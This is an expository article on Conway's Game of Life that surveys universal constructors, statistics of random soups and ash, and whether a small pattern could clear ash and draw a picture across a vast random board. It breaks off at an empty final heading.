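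### Fates that no program can predict

Because Life can run any program, no general method can determine whether a pattern will eventually die out. Conway proposed that a computer in Life could destroy itself when it finished, leaving an empty board. If a program could predict whether every finite pattern dies out, we could use it to determine whether any given Turing machine halts, by building the machine in Life so that it destroys itself on halting. Turing proved that no program can determine whether every machine halts.

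Many individual patterns are still easy to predict, and the result depends on unlimited space. A finite board must eventually repeat a state, so running it long enough always gives the answer. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games, describes the extinction question in a bounded region as PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. Flint's control question concerns a finite board after a fixed number of steps, so undecidability doesn't rule out answering it, but simulating 10⁶⁰ cells for 10⁶⁰ steps would take 10¹²⁰ cell updates.

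### Building from a coded description

A universal constructor reads a coded description of a pattern and builds the pattern. John von Neumann designed the first one in the 1940s, for an automaton with 29 cell states. It replicates by using its own description twice, first following it to build a copy of itself and then copying it for the offspring. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová point out in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) that von Neumann distinguished these two uses before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

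Constructors in Life usually work by slow salvo, a series of gliders that travel in the same direction and hit a target one at a time. The target settles after each hit, so the next glider can arrive at almost any later time. Paul Chapman and Dave Greene used this method in the first prototype in 2004. Chapman (2004), in *A Prototype Programmable Universal Constructor for Conway's Life*, explains that its program is a line of boats, which stand for 1, and blocks, which stand for 0. The machine reads one object every 850 steps by firing gliders at it. The instructions control a construction arm made of two blocks, an "elbow" and a "hand", where the building happens. In the demonstration, the arm turned a block into an eater, and the machine shut down after 122,221 steps. Chapman and Greene claimed universality only tentatively. According to b3s23life's *New Wrinkles in the Slow-Salvo Construction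 Game* (2014), a history on Greene's blog, the original machine was so hard to program that it has only ever built eaters.

Andrew Wade's Gemini, published in May 2010, builds a complete copy of itself. It has identical machinery at each end of a long tape of gliders, with two arms for construction and one for demolition. Gemini demolishes the old copy as it builds the new one, so it is really a spaceship, although Calopteryx's post on the technology site Slashdot was titled *First Self-Replicating Creature Spawned In Conway's Game of Life*. In b3s23life's *New Technology from the Replicator Project* (2013), Greene explains that a later design leaves the parent in place, but the single child blocks the parent from making another.

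The first pattern in Life whose copies can multiply without limit was Adam Goucher's 0E0P metacell, which he announced in cp4space's *Fully self-directed replication* (2018). A metacell is a large machine that acts as one cell of another automaton. This one receives a number from 1 to 7 from each of its four neighbours, or 0 where there is no neighbour. It combines these inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, into the number 8³*a* + 8²*b* + 8*c* + *d* and uses it to look up its next state in a table with 4,096 entries. If the state is 0, it destroys itself. Otherwise it builds a copy in every vacant neighbouring space, sends its new state to its neighbours and then destroys itself. Depending on the table, a colony can spread, die out or imitate Life.

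### Anything gliders can build, from 15 gliders

Since November 2022, enthusiasts have known how to build any pattern that colliding gliders can produce (a "glider-constructible" pattern) from 15 gliders on an otherwise empty board. Some patterns can't be produced by any glider collision. The design, called the reverse caber-tosser, encodes the recipe for a pattern in the distance between the gliders, because 15 gliders have few other features that could encode it.

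Suppose an object approaches from *D* cells away along a diagonal, moving one cell every 12 steps. A glider is three times as fast, so it reaches the object after 3*D* steps and takes another 3*D* to return. In those 6*D* steps the object has moved *D*/2 cells, so each round trip halves the distance. The machine also detects whether each halving leaves a remainder, and it uses these bits as its building instructions. In a simplified version that starts from 13, the halved distances are 6, 3, 1 and 0, with remainders 1, 0, 1 and 1.

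biggieblog's *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* breaks down the 1,665,791 bits needed to build one pattern, a decimal counter. About three quarters go into making a more efficient constructor, and another 133,900 clear up most of the mess. The counter itself takes 58,173, or 3.5%. Since each extra bit doubles the starting distance, the distance in cells is a number with more than 500,000 digits. By this method, the 10³⁰-cell width of Flint's board could encode only about 100 bits. No computer can run the full construction, so its designers demonstrated it with an equivalent pattern in which extra spaceships supply most of the bits. In 2024 Vladan Majerech cut the recipe for another target from 1,860,467 bits to 862,565, according to LifeWiki's *Reverse caber-tosser*.

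A more recent construction starts as little more than a set of instructions. On December 1, 2025, an enthusiast known as Hippo.69 completed a spaceship that is only one cell high at one point in its cycle. LifeWiki's *Unidimensional spaceship* gives its length at that point as 3,707,300,605 cells, of which 30,555,709 are live. A reaction burns along part of the row like a fuse and releases spaceships, which build a machine that reads the rest of the row as a tape of instructions. The machine follows them to build a universal constructor, which rebuilds the whole row two cells further along. The cycle takes about 133 billion steps. By March 31, 2026, Hippo.69 had finished four smaller versions, the latest 544,434,677 cells long.

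### Can a mind in Life affect its surroundings?

A Turing machine's only contact with the outside world is through its tape. An intelligent program running on Rendell's machine could reason about anything written on the tape, even a whole simulated world, but it could not detect that a stray glider was about to hit one of the machine's stacks. A commenter on Flint's essay wrote that an AI needs only stable circuits to exist, but needs a physics that allows observation and manipulation if it is to shape its surroundings.

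Cotler and colleagues proved that an automaton can carry out any computation even if no pattern in it can replicate in more than a trivial way. In their one-dimensional automaton, moving heads compute like Turing machines and leave arrows on the cells they visit. A head halts at once if it comes near another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked. An intelligent program could run in this automaton, but it could never exchange messages with another one.

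Constructors in Life, by contrast, already act on the world by building objects outside themselves and demolishing old copies. Chapman and Greene's machine even has a simple sensor. It fires gliders at an object to detect whether the object is a boat or a block. Universal construction therefore shows that a pattern in Life can have a large, precisely planned influence on other cells.

However, the designers of all these machines knew what each one would encounter, and where. The 2004 machine fits in a rectangle of 4,235 by 2,765 cells. At the 3% density of typical ash, that rectangle would contain about 350,000 live cells that the designers had not planned for. The machine's arm would fire the same gliders whatever was in the way. The metacell checks for neighbours, but a stray block sends no signal, so the metacell would presumably treat the space as vacant and build into the block. Even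 the reverse caber-tosser's own debris caused difficulties. It differed wherever a glider had read a bit, so the designers had to adapt the clean-up.

Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, write that, to their knowledge, every earlier way of running unbounded computations in Life needs the rest of the board to be empty or at least not to interfere. Their method works in a finite region whatever surrounds it, but it guarantees only that if the region ends in a certain state, the intended computation took place there. An opponent who controls the surroundings can still stop the region from reaching that state.

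Life can also imitate any other two-dimensional automaton, including a sturdier one like Gacs's, which computes reliably even though its cells make random errors. Running such an automaton inside Life would not remove Life's fragility, because its reliability covers only simulated cells that enter the wrong state. A stray glider could wreck the machinery that simulates a cell, and the sturdier rule would then no longer apply there.

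Another commenter on Flint's essay doubted that running an AI and shaping the board are such separate problems. Random surroundings make both hard, so anyone who could keep an AI running in them could probably build a much simpler device to draw Flint's smiley face. This argument seems right for random boards. Universality, as demonstrated by Rendell's machine, means that an intelligent program could run on a carefully prepared board, but not that it would last long in ash.

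A third commenter proposed skipping the AI and using a programmed constructor to place the picture cell by cell. Someone pointed out in reply that this plan assumes an empty board. On a Turing machine's tape, the plan would work whatever the initial symbols were, because the head can overwrite any symbol and no symbol can damage the head. In Life, a constructor would first have to clear the ash, which is made of the same cells as the constructor and can destroy it.

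## What does a random board turn into?

A constructor on a random board would have to deal with ash because almost every soup turns into it. Beer studied how this happens in his 2020 work on the origin of gliders. He used 100-by-100 grids with opposite edges joined, so a glider leaving on one side comes back on the other. Each cell started live with probability *p*.

### How a soup thins out

For any *p* from 0.15 to 0.6, the density of live cells ends up near 0.029, or about one cell in 35. The first few steps depend on *p*. After that, the density falls by about 22% each time the number of steps *t* doubles (roughly in proportion to *t*^(−0.36)), until it levels off.

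In *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, Cornu and Hilhorst (2018) ran boards up to 512 cells wide and put the final density at 0.02872. They subtracted this figure before fitting a curve and got a steeper exponent, about −0.5, between steps 10 and 1,000. After about 2,000 steps, the excess over the final density shrinks faster still, by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 1,800 steps.

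Cornu and Hilhorst conclude that Life is close to the border between activity that dies out and activity that spreads everywhere, but on the side where it dies out. Per Bak and colleagues had claimed that Life organizes itself into a critical state, which lies on that border. If it did, the slow decline before the faster fall should last longer on larger boards, but beyond a certain size it doesn't. The states of two cells are correlated only over distances of about 50 cells.

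Settling time grows slowly with board size. Cornu and Hilhorst found that the most likely settling time for a large board *L* cells wide is about 2 × 1,800 × ln *L* steps, so doubling the width adds only about 2,500 steps. For Flint's board, which is 10³⁰ cells wide, the formula gives about 250,000 steps. This estimate is a huge extrapolation and leaves out rare patterns that stay active much longer. Still, no influence can travel more than 250,000 cells in that time, so a machine starting in one corner would encounter ash almost everywhere it went.

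It isn't obvious why the density ends up so low. If each cell were live with probability *p*, independently of the others, the density one step later would be

28*p*³(1 − *p*)⁵(3 − *p*).

This is exact for the first step of a soup. If it held at every step, a board could stay at a density of 0.37 indefinitely. *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state in the multiverse* (2014) confirms this in simulations that give each cell eight new random neighbours at every step. On a real board the neighbours stay the same, and chance variations in the starting density open up empty patches, which can refill only from their edges.

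Soups that start near this density also last longest on average, and *The Maximal Lifespan of Patterns in Conway's Game of Life* gives the peak as 37.5%. But a settled board can be dense under Life's rule. For example, a board tiled with blocks one cell apart has four live cells in every nine and never changes.

If *p* is far enough outside Beer's range, his grids end up empty. The changeover is gradual and centres on *p* ≈ 0.065 at the low end and *p* ≈ 0.757 at the high end. The formula gives low densities after one step from both starting points, 1.6% and 2.3%, because the first board has too few live cells for many births and most cells on the second die of overcrowding. According to *A Two-Player Game of Life*, overcrowding kills everything in the first step if *p* is above about 0.85. This slightly exaggerates the effect, since about 0.3% of cells are live after one step at 0.85.

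### The rise and fall of gliders

Since each of a glider's 16 configurations has 22 cells, five of them live, the chance of finding a glider at a given place in a fresh soup is

16*p*⁵(1 − *p*)¹⁷.

The average number of gliders in the starting soup is highest at *p* = 5/22, or about 0.23, which is the share of live cells in a glider when the dead cells around it are counted. At that density, a grid of 10,000 cells contains 1.2 gliders on average. At *p* = 0.5, only about one grid of that size in 26 contains a glider.

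Almost all of these gliders disappear in the first step, because they are surrounded by soup. Even at *p* = 5/22, the 24 cells closest to a glider are all dead only about 0.2% of the time, and most other arrangements of those cells destroy it. New gliders more than replace the ones that disappear. To calculate how many form, Beer used seven-by-seven squares, each of which determines its central five-by-five square one step later. He counted the seven-by-seven squares that produce a glider, sorted them by their number of live cells *k*, and weighted each by its probability, *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)⁴⁹⁻ᵏ.

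More than 40 billion of the 563 trillion possible squares have a glider in the centre one step later. At *p* = 0.5 all squares are equally likely, so the density of gliders in the soup rises in a single step from one per 262,000 cells to about one per 14,000. Since only 1 in 786 gliders survives in such surroundings, only about one in 15,000 of the gliders at step 1 was there at the start. Beer therefore questions whether gliders have an "origin" in the sense of a single event.

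Exact counts take too much computation at later steps, so he estimated the counts from random samples. For *p* between 0.2 and 0.6, the number of gliders peaks near step 60 and then declines over several thousand steps. Gliders form and break up at almost the same rate, with slightly more forming before the peak and slightly more breaking up after it.

Gliders don't last long in ash. LifeWiki's *Block* estimates that a large settled board has one block per 473 cells. A glider hits a block if it approaches on any of 12 lanes, so it would move about 39 cells diagonally, on average, before hitting one. If the other objects in the ash each take up about as many lanes, the average distance before it hits anything falls to about 13 cells.

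Beer found exceptions in two narrow ranges of *p*, near the densities at which his grids start to end up empty. In these ranges, a few gliders survive indefinitely because the soup is active enough to produce them but leaves so little ash that some have a clear path. On a small grid with joined edges, a glider with a clear path circles forever. On a larger board with equally sparse ash, its path would be longer, so it would be more likely to hit something.

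### What the ash contains

Turney (2020), in *Evolution, Symbiosis, and Autopoiesis in the Game of Life*, compares a settling soup to a forest fire. Enthusiasts have counted the ash on a large scale. From 2009 to 2011 Nathaniel Johnston ran a search in which volunteers' computers settled at least 6.4 billion soups. Each began as a 20-by-20 square, half live on average, on an otherwise empty infinite board. A server crash later destroyed the data, but LifeWiki's *The Online Life-Like CA Soup Search* preserves the main counts. They cover 174.6 billion objects, about 27 per soup:

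| Object | Number found | Share of all objects |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 54.0 billion | 30.9% |
| Blinker | 50.0 billion | 28.6% |
| Beehive | 28.7 billion | 16.4% |
| Glider | 15.1 billion | 8.6% |
| Loaf | 8.5 billion | 4.9% |
| Boat | 7.9 billion | 4.5% |
| Ship (a six-cell still life) | 5.3 billion | 3.0% |
| Standard eater | 27.5 million | 0.016% |
| Lightweight spaceship | 22.8 million | 0.013% |

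The first seven kinds make up 97% of the total. Adam Goucher's Catagolue, a similar but far larger census, began in 2015 and uses 16-by-16 soups. By June 2, 2026, it had covered at least 587 trillion soups and 7.3 quadrillion objects of 553,848 types, according to LifeWiki's *Catagolue/Snippet*. Blocks make up 30.9% of its objects too.

Neither census exactly represents a board that is random everywhere. A glider that leaves a small soup flies off into empty space and counts as a surviving object, whereas on a full board it would almost certainly hit something. Crowding also changes the other proportions. An earlier census by Achim Flammenkamp, on a board with joined edges, found slightly more blinkers than blocks. This appears to be because an active pattern called the Herschel leaves two blocks behind if it has enough room to develop.

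The most common objects are those that many different patterns turn into. According to LifeWiki's *Beehive*, nine arrangements of four live cells produce a beehive, and about a third of beehives come from a reaction that makes four beehives at once. An object's frequency in a fresh soup is a poor guide to how common it will become. The pond, an eight-cell still life, was the rarest of twelve common objects in Beer's starting grids, but it later became more common than four of the others.

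Eaters are a particular problem for a machine that clears ash by firing gliders, because they can absorb the gliders. LifeWiki puts them in frequency class 11, which means they are about 2¹¹, or 2,048, times rarer than blocks, or one per 970,000 cells. A rectangle of ash as large as Chapman and Greene's constructor would contain about 77,000 objects, including 25,000 blocks and a dozen eaters. Most of the objects the machine met would be of a few common kinds, but it couldn't rely on meeting only those.

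### Could a rival machine arise by luck?

Suppose each of the 10⁶⁰ cells on Flint's board starts live with probability one half. A given pattern of *n* cells, counting the dead ones, then has a chance of 1/2ⁿ of appearing at any one position. There are about 10⁶⁰ positions, so the expected number of copies is

10⁶⁰ / 2ⁿ.

The expected number of copies of a given *n*-cell pattern is above one when *n* is at most 199. A 14-by-14 square has 196 cells, so any given pattern of that size should occur about ten times. A 15-by-15 square has 225 cells, and the chance of finding a copy of a given pattern of that size is about 1 in 54 million.

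A 14-by-14 square has room for an eater or a few gliders, but not for most machinery. Gosper's gun occupies a rectangle of 324 cells, so the expected number of ready-made guns in the starting soup is about 3 × 10⁻³⁸. Chapman and Greene's constructor occupies about 11.7 million cells. The board would need a number of cells with about 3.5 million digits before we would expect the soup to contain one copy.

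A pattern also needs empty space around it to grow. The thread *Making switch-engines*, which lists the smallest known patterns that grow forever, mentions one that fits in a five-by-five square. Flint's board would contain about 3 × 10⁵² copies of it, but nearly all would have random live cells right next to them. Even a copy in the middle of an otherwise empty 14-by-14 square could be disturbed within five steps.

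The limit of 199 cells applies only to patterns present at the start. The rule can build larger patterns out of smaller ones, and it makes some small patterns much more common. At the start, a block with a one-cell margin of dead cells occurs once per 65,536 cells, and a standard eater with the same margin once per 34 million. In ash, blocks are about 140 times more common than at the start, and eaters about 35 times. Flint's board has room for about 7 × 10⁴² times as many 16-by-16 soups as Catagolue has examined. According to LifeWiki's *Natural*, no soup without built-in symmetry had produced a Gosper gun as of March 2025, but on a board that size some soup may well produce one.

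A machine that could compete for the board is much less likely to appear by chance than a gun. Some of its cells might not matter, but if more than about 200 must be in one exact arrangement, we shouldn't expect to find it. Many designs might work, which would raise this limit, but only by one cell each time the number of designs doubles. The remaining possibility is a seed of fewer than 200 cells that grows into a capable machine despite the soup around it. We can't rule this out by counting, but nobody has found such a seed.

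Experiments suggest that small patterns win territory in a cruder way. Turney and colleagues evolved seed patterns by making them compete in a two-player version of Life, and the fittest seeds tended to leave more ash, of more kinds. A machine placed in the corner of Flint's board would therefore probably encounter a lot of debris but no opponents.

### Sparser soups

When fewer cells start out live, a pattern's odds of appearing depend mostly on how many live cells it needs, because dead cells are plentiful. Suppose only one cell in a trillion is live at the start. Flint's board would then contain about 10²⁴ copies of any given arrangement of three neighbouring live cells, but only about one copy of any given arrangement of five. Some of the groups of three would be blinkers, and others would be L shapes, which become blocks in one step. Blocks and blinkers would outnumber all other objects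 that form by billions to one. A glider has five live cells and 16 possible configurations, so there would be about 16 gliders on the entire board.

At that density, the first gliders would also travel about 10³⁴ cells before hitting a block or blinker, thousands of times the width of Flint's board. On an infinite board they would eventually hit one. Small groups of live cells die out on most of the small grids Beer used, but on a large enough board some groups of three or more always survive. Beer's finding that sparse soups end up empty therefore depends on the size of his grids.

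Nick Gotts, an enthusiast who started the *Making switch-engines* thread, studies what happens on such boards in the long run. A switch engine is a moving pattern that leaves debris behind. Eight live cells can start one, but its debris then catches up and destroys it. Ten cells can start one that continues forever, laying a trail of blocks or sending out a stream of gliders. Paul Callahan checked all patterns of up to nine cells and found none that grow without limit.

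In ordinary ash, with one object for every 153 cells, a switch engine would soon run into something, but in a very sparse soup it could travel an enormous distance. Gotts expects switch engines to dominate such sparse boards eventually. They would arise when a single glider or R-pentomino set off a chain of collisions with blocks and blinkers present from the start. His best recipe used 49 blocks and blinkers. He guessed that fewer than ten would be enough, but could prove only that two were not. He also expects nearly all of these switch engines to be destroyed in the end. For example, some switch engines send out a stream of gliders, and a glider crossing the path of one of these could hit the stream and create a blockage. The wreckage would then affect whatever ran into it and produce further complexity.

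## Can a small pattern steer a large random region?

In Flint's control question, the board is 10³⁰ cells wide and 10³⁰ high. Someone chooses the starting state of a square in the top left corner, 10²⁰ cells on each side, without seeing the rest of the board, which is random. Flint asks whether some starting state of the square would make the whole board resemble a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps. The square covers only one part in 10²⁰ of the board, though Flint is willing to scale up all the numbers if the engineering needs more room.

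No corner pattern could succeed on every board. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Flint's essay, imagined a board containing only the corner pattern and a copy of it, rotated by 180 degrees, in the opposite corner. The rule works the same in every direction, so the board would keep this symmetry forever and could never become a smiley face, which lacks it. Charlie Steiner made the more general objection that the random region might contain a rival pattern that draws something else.

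Such boards are extremely rare. Kennaway's board is one of about 2^(10⁶⁰) ways to fill the random region, and a rival machine is very unlikely to arise by chance on a board of this size. Flint therefore changed the question to allow some failures, but the essay is inconsistent about the required success rate, which is at least 99% of boards in the main text and at least 1% in the appendix.

A machine in the corner would have to survive the nearby chaos until the soup settles. It would then have to clear some ash, build something in the cleared space, and repeat this across the board before drawing the face. Universal constructors can already build in empty space, so most of the doubt is about whether the machine could clear the ash.

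### Surviving the start

If Cornu and Hilhorst's formula holds at this scale, the random region settles after about 250,000 steps. Until then, gliders will fly out of it into the corner. Gliders can cross empty space, but blocks can stop them. *Life inside the game of life*, a discussion among enthusiasts, mentions an old idea of surrounding a machine with a field of widely spaced blocks. When a glider hits a lone block, no glider comes out, and the block usually moves or disappears.

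One suggestion for Flint's board is a border a million cells thick, filled with blocks at a density of 0.1%. If that means one live cell in 1,000, there is one block per 4,000 cells, and a glider would travel about 330 cells diagonally, on average, before hitting a block. A glider would be very unlikely to cross the border. Collisions would wear away the blocks, but the soup would probably stop producing gliders long before the border was gone.

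Under a blog post by mmcirvin (2011) about replicators in random soups, a commenter called acw expected that no membrane could protect a pattern's core from random surroundings, because "Chaos is too radioactive." acw challenged readers to design a core *N* cells wide inside a membrane *N* cells thick, for any *N* they liked. The pattern runs once on an otherwise empty board 100*N* cells wide, and once with random surroundings. The core must be in the same state both times after, say, 1,000*N* steps.

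A thick enough field of blocks might well meet this challenge, since a soup is dangerous only until it settles. But a machine that stays behind its barrier can't draw anything. A commenter in *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, an earlier discussion of much the same problem, pointed out that a machine has to take its barrier down to expand.

### Tunnels through the ash

Enthusiasts often clear debris they can predict, as the designers of the reverse caber-tosser did. Random ash is harder to clear because the designer can't know what the machine will hit. Callahan (1994), in *Louis Howell's question of block clearing in life (simple solution)*, gave a method that is certain to work in the special case of a field containing only blocks, spaced widely enough that destroying one doesn't affect the others.

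Callahan's method fires gliders in groups of three along the edge of the field. Each group destroys the first block it meets on the outermost diagonal. If no diagonal touches more than *k* blocks, *k* groups are enough to clear that diagonal. The machine then aims at the next diagonal and repeats the process. It doesn't need to detect anything, because it fires *k* groups at every diagonal.

Because histories in Life can merge but never split, repeated collisions can only reduce the number of possible states. A designer can hope to keep reducing it until only empty space remains. Callahan doubted that this would work in dense ash, because explosions there spread well beyond the objects that cause them. Howell added that even in a very sparse field, small objects might not be far apart.

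For ordinary ash, Callahan proposed tunnelling, which means firing gliders along one lane until they cut a path. In informal tests with a glider every 30 steps, the stream made progress for a while, then set off an explosion. The gliders that followed fed the explosion, which always seemed to grow back along the path to the stream's source. Callahan suggested stopping the stream from time to time to let the debris settle.

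*Life inside the game of life* describes a later experiment by an enthusiast called itaibn, who tried streams with more time between gliders. A script filled a long diagonal strip with soup, let it settle for 20,000 steps, and then added a glider at one end at regular intervals. Streams with a glider every 200 or 1,000 steps cut paths through the ash, while streams with one every 30 or 100 steps didn't seem to. At one glider per 200 steps, it took about 20 gliders on average to lengthen the path by one cell. Some paths reached 10,000 cells, which at that rate takes about 200,000 gliders and 40 million steps.

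Progress was irregular, and a path could grow or shrink by hundreds of cells by chance. Streams with an odd interval seemed to do worse than those with an even one, though itaibn wasn't sure of this and ran no statistical tests.

These experiments were easier than the real task in two ways. The published script wipes the cells around the source before it places each glider, so an explosion that reaches the source does no harm. In an earlier test, debris reached the source twice and would probably have wrecked a real gun. The strip was also only a few hundred cells wide, with empty space on both sides, so stray gliders could escape instead of hitting more ash. The results do show that a slow stream can advance on average, which Callahan had only conjectured.

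Some objects can stop a stream of gliders altogether. A crystal is a regular pattern that grows back toward the gliders' source as they hit it. itaibn saw many crystals form, but they were wider than the path, so they ran into the ash beside it and broke up. Eaters are a more serious obstacle, as are "boat-bit catchers", which turn one glider into a boat that the next glider removes.

itaibn first used the frequency of eaters in ash to calculate that a path could reach 2.6 million cells before an eater blocked it. After seeing several blockages in much shorter paths, itaibn called this a vast overestimate. One likely reason is that the stream makes new ash with every explosion. At 20 gliders per cell, it has many chances to create an eater as well as to hit an existing one. A less regular stream could remove some of the objects that block it, including the most common one, a boat-bit catcher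 involving a beacon (a small oscillator).

### From a tunnel to a clearing

To make a tunnel, the stream needs to clear only one lane. It can leave debris to the side, which does no harm if nothing disturbs it again. When a machine clears a wider region, the same debris lands in areas that the machine has already cleared or still has to clear.

Attempts to widen the path have mostly failed. itaibn fired 1,000 gliders along one lane, then 1,000 along a lane one cell over, and so on. This seemed to work at first, but in January 2015 itaibn reported that further tests had shown it didn't. In 2021 Oscar Cunningham, who had built several large self-constructing patterns, slowly fired gliders into ash along 20 adjacent lanes, hoping to carve a path 20 cells wide. The collisions made more ash than they destroyed, and a "stalagmite" of ash grew back toward the source. Someone who had tried the same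 thing with glider guns reported the same result.

A machine might also work without a clearing. Callahan wondered about replicators that live in a network of criss-crossing tunnels through the ash. itaibn similarly suggested putting simple logic gates where tunnels cross, so that a machine would need to clear only enough space for one gate at a time. Such a network might spread a long way, but it wouldn't produce Flint's picture because most of the board would still be ash.

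Dave Greene, who worked on the 2004 universal constructor, has proposed a more careful way to clear an area. He described one version in January 2009, in reply to Shintyakov (2008), in *Ash*, an online discussion of the statistics of ash, and a more detailed one in *Life inside the game of life*. The machine works as follows:

1. It cuts a tunnel with a stream of gliders and pushes a block along it, to serve as the elbow of a construction arm.
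2. Through the elbow, it sets off a small reaction next to the first cell it wants to test. The reaction produces a spark, a few short-lived live cells that should destroy a common object such as a block or a blinker.
3. If the space was empty, the reaction also sends a glider back to the machine as an "all clear" signal, and the machine moves on to the next cell.
4. If no signal comes back, the spark has hit something and may have made new ash. The machine clears the tunnel again, replaces the elbow and restarts from the first cell.

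The machine does not need to identify the objects it hits. If a spark sets off an explosion, the explosion at least turns an uncommon object into fresh ash, mostly common objects that the next spark may be able to handle. If the machine keeps failing at the same cell, an eater is probably absorbing the test reaction, so the machine switches to another reaction.

Greene acknowledged that nobody had found a suitable spark. Some arrangements of ash would also send back a glider of their own at the right moment, causing the machine to start building in space that wasn't clear. The explosions might undo the work faster than the machine could repeat it. In 2009 he thought a reliable cleaner "very unlikely to exist", but warned that experience on small boards might be a poor guide to what is possible on an infinite one.

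He had become more hopeful by late 2021. Commenting on Flint's essay, he pointed to experiments that enthusiasts had posted that October. The experiments made it look much more likely than a year before that a machine could clear random ash, though they didn't fully prove it. He wrote that such a machine wouldn't be foolproof but might be reliable enough for a very slow smiley-face constructor to succeed more than 99% of the time.

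Five years after Flint's essay, the search was still going on. *Construction Challenges and Ideas (2026)*, a post from the summer of 2026, mentions that an enthusiast called PK22 had been looking for groups of spaceships that clear ash. PK22 instead found that a block can absorb a certain pair, one lightweight and one middleweight spaceship. Other enthusiasts welcomed the reaction and used it to make oscillators. But it counts against using that pair to clear ash, because blocks are the most common objects in ash.

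### Why looking is dangerous

The main argument against the possibility of a cleaner is that a machine in Life can examine ash only by firing something into it and detecting what comes back. Telling empty space from ash this way is fairly easy, but a probe that hits an object usually changes it, often makes the ash grow, and may send gliders back toward the machine. One sceptic concludes that the problem of clearing a large area of random ash can't be solved.

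A machine could try to allow for this by calculation. According to a commenter in *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, it would have to consider everything the probe might have hit and everything each collision might have left behind. It would then choose its next probe accordingly, and repeat this until it knew what was there well enough to clear it away. The commenter expected such a machine to move no faster than a "glacial pace", even with the best possible technology.

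Another participant in that discussion proposed a kind of radar. The machine would send out a moving pattern that continually fires gliders back, and if the gliders stopped arriving, that would mean something had got in the way. Someone replied that real radar works because light is much faster than most of the things it detects. In Life, the fastest debris from a collision travels as fast as any signal about it, so this debris would arrive at the same time as the warning.

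This reply is strongest while the soup is still active. Settled ash stays as it is until something disturbs it, so the machine could put up a shield, fire one probe and wait for everything to stop moving before firing another. If the average probe removes more ash than it creates, repeated probing should eventually clear the area. If not, waiting and calculating won't help unless the machine can find better probes. In Cunningham's experiment, the gliders created more ash than they removed, but the experiment tested only a steady barrage.

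### How reliable must a replicator be?

The optimists' best argument is that a machine that copies itself can afford to fail often. In Greene's words, the cleaning process "just has to fail less than one time in two". Suppose that each time a machine tries to make a copy, it either succeeds and survives, or fails and is destroyed. If it fails with probability *f*, the average number of machines after one attempt is

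2(1 − *f*),

which is more than one if *f* is less than one half. The number of machines then tends to grow, although an early run of failures may still wipe them out. For a single starting machine, the chance that all of its descendants eventually die out is *f*/(1 − *f*). If *f* is 0.4, that is two thirds.

A single such machine would therefore have a one in three chance of spreading, which meets Flint's 1% standard but not the 99% one. Twelve independent machines would all die out with probability (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, so the chance that at least one spreads would be about 99.2%, which meets both standards. Flint's corner has room for far more than twelve, so the inconsistency in the essay may not matter much.

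The calculation is too optimistic in some respects, though. It assumes that every machine has room for a copy, but only machines at the edge of the cleared region have new ground next to them. Failures at the edge also leave wreckage that may damage neighbouring machines and that the remaining machines have to clear. The true limit on *f* must be lower than one half, and the machines' failures wouldn't be independent.

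acw reports that Gosper, whose group found the first glider gun, believed that evolving replicators would eventually dominate any large enough random board, even without a designer. Gosper argued that if a robust replicator is possible, a large enough random board already contains one at the start, and it will multiply. acw disagreed only about whether robust replicators are possible. Even if Gosper is right, his argument applies only to boards far larger than Flint's. We shouldn't expect to find any specified pattern of more than about 200 cells on a random board of Flint's size.

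mmcirvin doubted that complicated replicators would win in any case. Some simple patterns already fill empty space at a rate proportional to the square of time, which is as fast as anything can spread in Life, and they are much more likely to arise by chance. But they too are fragile, and can't spread properly into ash. mmcirvin wondered whether some of them might cope with it better than others, which would be fairly easy to test.

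Sparse boards give replicators a better chance. Conway believed that living patterns would emerge and evolve on huge random boards with about one live cell in a billion, according to William Poundstone's book *The Recursive Universe*, cited by a commenter in *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*. At that density, the first blocks and blinkers would be very roughly 10¹³ cells apart, so a machine could usually build a copy without clearing anything. According to b3s23life, Rich Schroeppel reached a similar conclusion in 1992. He showed that chains of collisions on a sparse board would eventually produce arbitrarily long series of gliders travelling in one direction, and conjectured that one such series, aimed at a distant block, would build a replicator. Howell's warning still applies, because the board would fill with debris once the replicators had been running for a while.

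### Is there enough time?

At itaibn's rate of 20 gliders per cell and 200 steps per glider, a stream takes 4,000 steps to advance by one cell. Clearing all 10⁶⁰ cells one after another would therefore take

4,000 × 10⁶⁰ = 4 × 10⁶³ steps,

or 4,000 times as long as Flint allows. A glider's path is a few cells wide, which would reduce the total several times over, but not nearly enough. The work has to go on in many places at once.

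The machines also have to spread through the region, because they can't do all the work from the corner. A signal moving at a glider's speed takes about 8 × 10³⁰ steps to reach a place 10³⁰ cells away and return. In 10⁶⁰ steps, a machine that waited for each signal to return could test only about 10²⁹ cells at that distance.

If they do, there is plenty of time. Suppose that each machine is a million cells wide and has to clear a patch of its own size before building a copy there. Crossing the board takes 10²⁴ generations of machines, so each generation can last 10³⁶ steps. The patch has 10¹² cells, and a test takes up to about 8 million steps there and back, so one pass of Greene's procedure takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ steps. Each machine therefore has time for more than 10¹⁷ passes. With one object per 153 cells, its patch would contain about 6.5 billion objects at the start, so restarting from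 the first cell after each object would use only a tiny fraction of the time.

A bigger patch takes longer to test and contains more objects that force a restart, so a machine much more than 60 million cells wide would run out of time if it had to restart for every object. Greene's method is extremely slow, but Flint's deadline is so distant that this doesn't rule it out.

### Drawing the face

To answer Flint's question, replicators would have to leave a particular picture behind, not just fill the board. Each machine could carry its row and column as two numbers of about 80 bits, and add or subtract one when it builds a copy in an adjacent patch. It could calculate from its position whether its patch belongs to the lines of the face or to the background. It would then fill the patch with blocks or leave it empty, and destroy itself as the 0E0P metacell does.

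Blocks placed one cell apart make 44% of the cells live, so they would stand out clearly against an empty background, and even against ordinary ash. A designer could therefore leave ash in the background and clear only the lines of the face.

The picture also has to last until step 10⁶⁰. If a machine next to a finished patch broke down, its gliders could start a reaction among the closely packed blocks. It would be safer for every machine to carry a clock and start drawing only when the whole board was likely to be clear. A 200-bit counter can reach 10⁶⁰. All of this is easy compared with clearing the ash, but it requires more reliability than spreading does. A population of replicators can grow even if 40% of attempts fail, but if the failures left wreckage over 40% of the board, the face might be hard to recognize.

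### What would settle the question?

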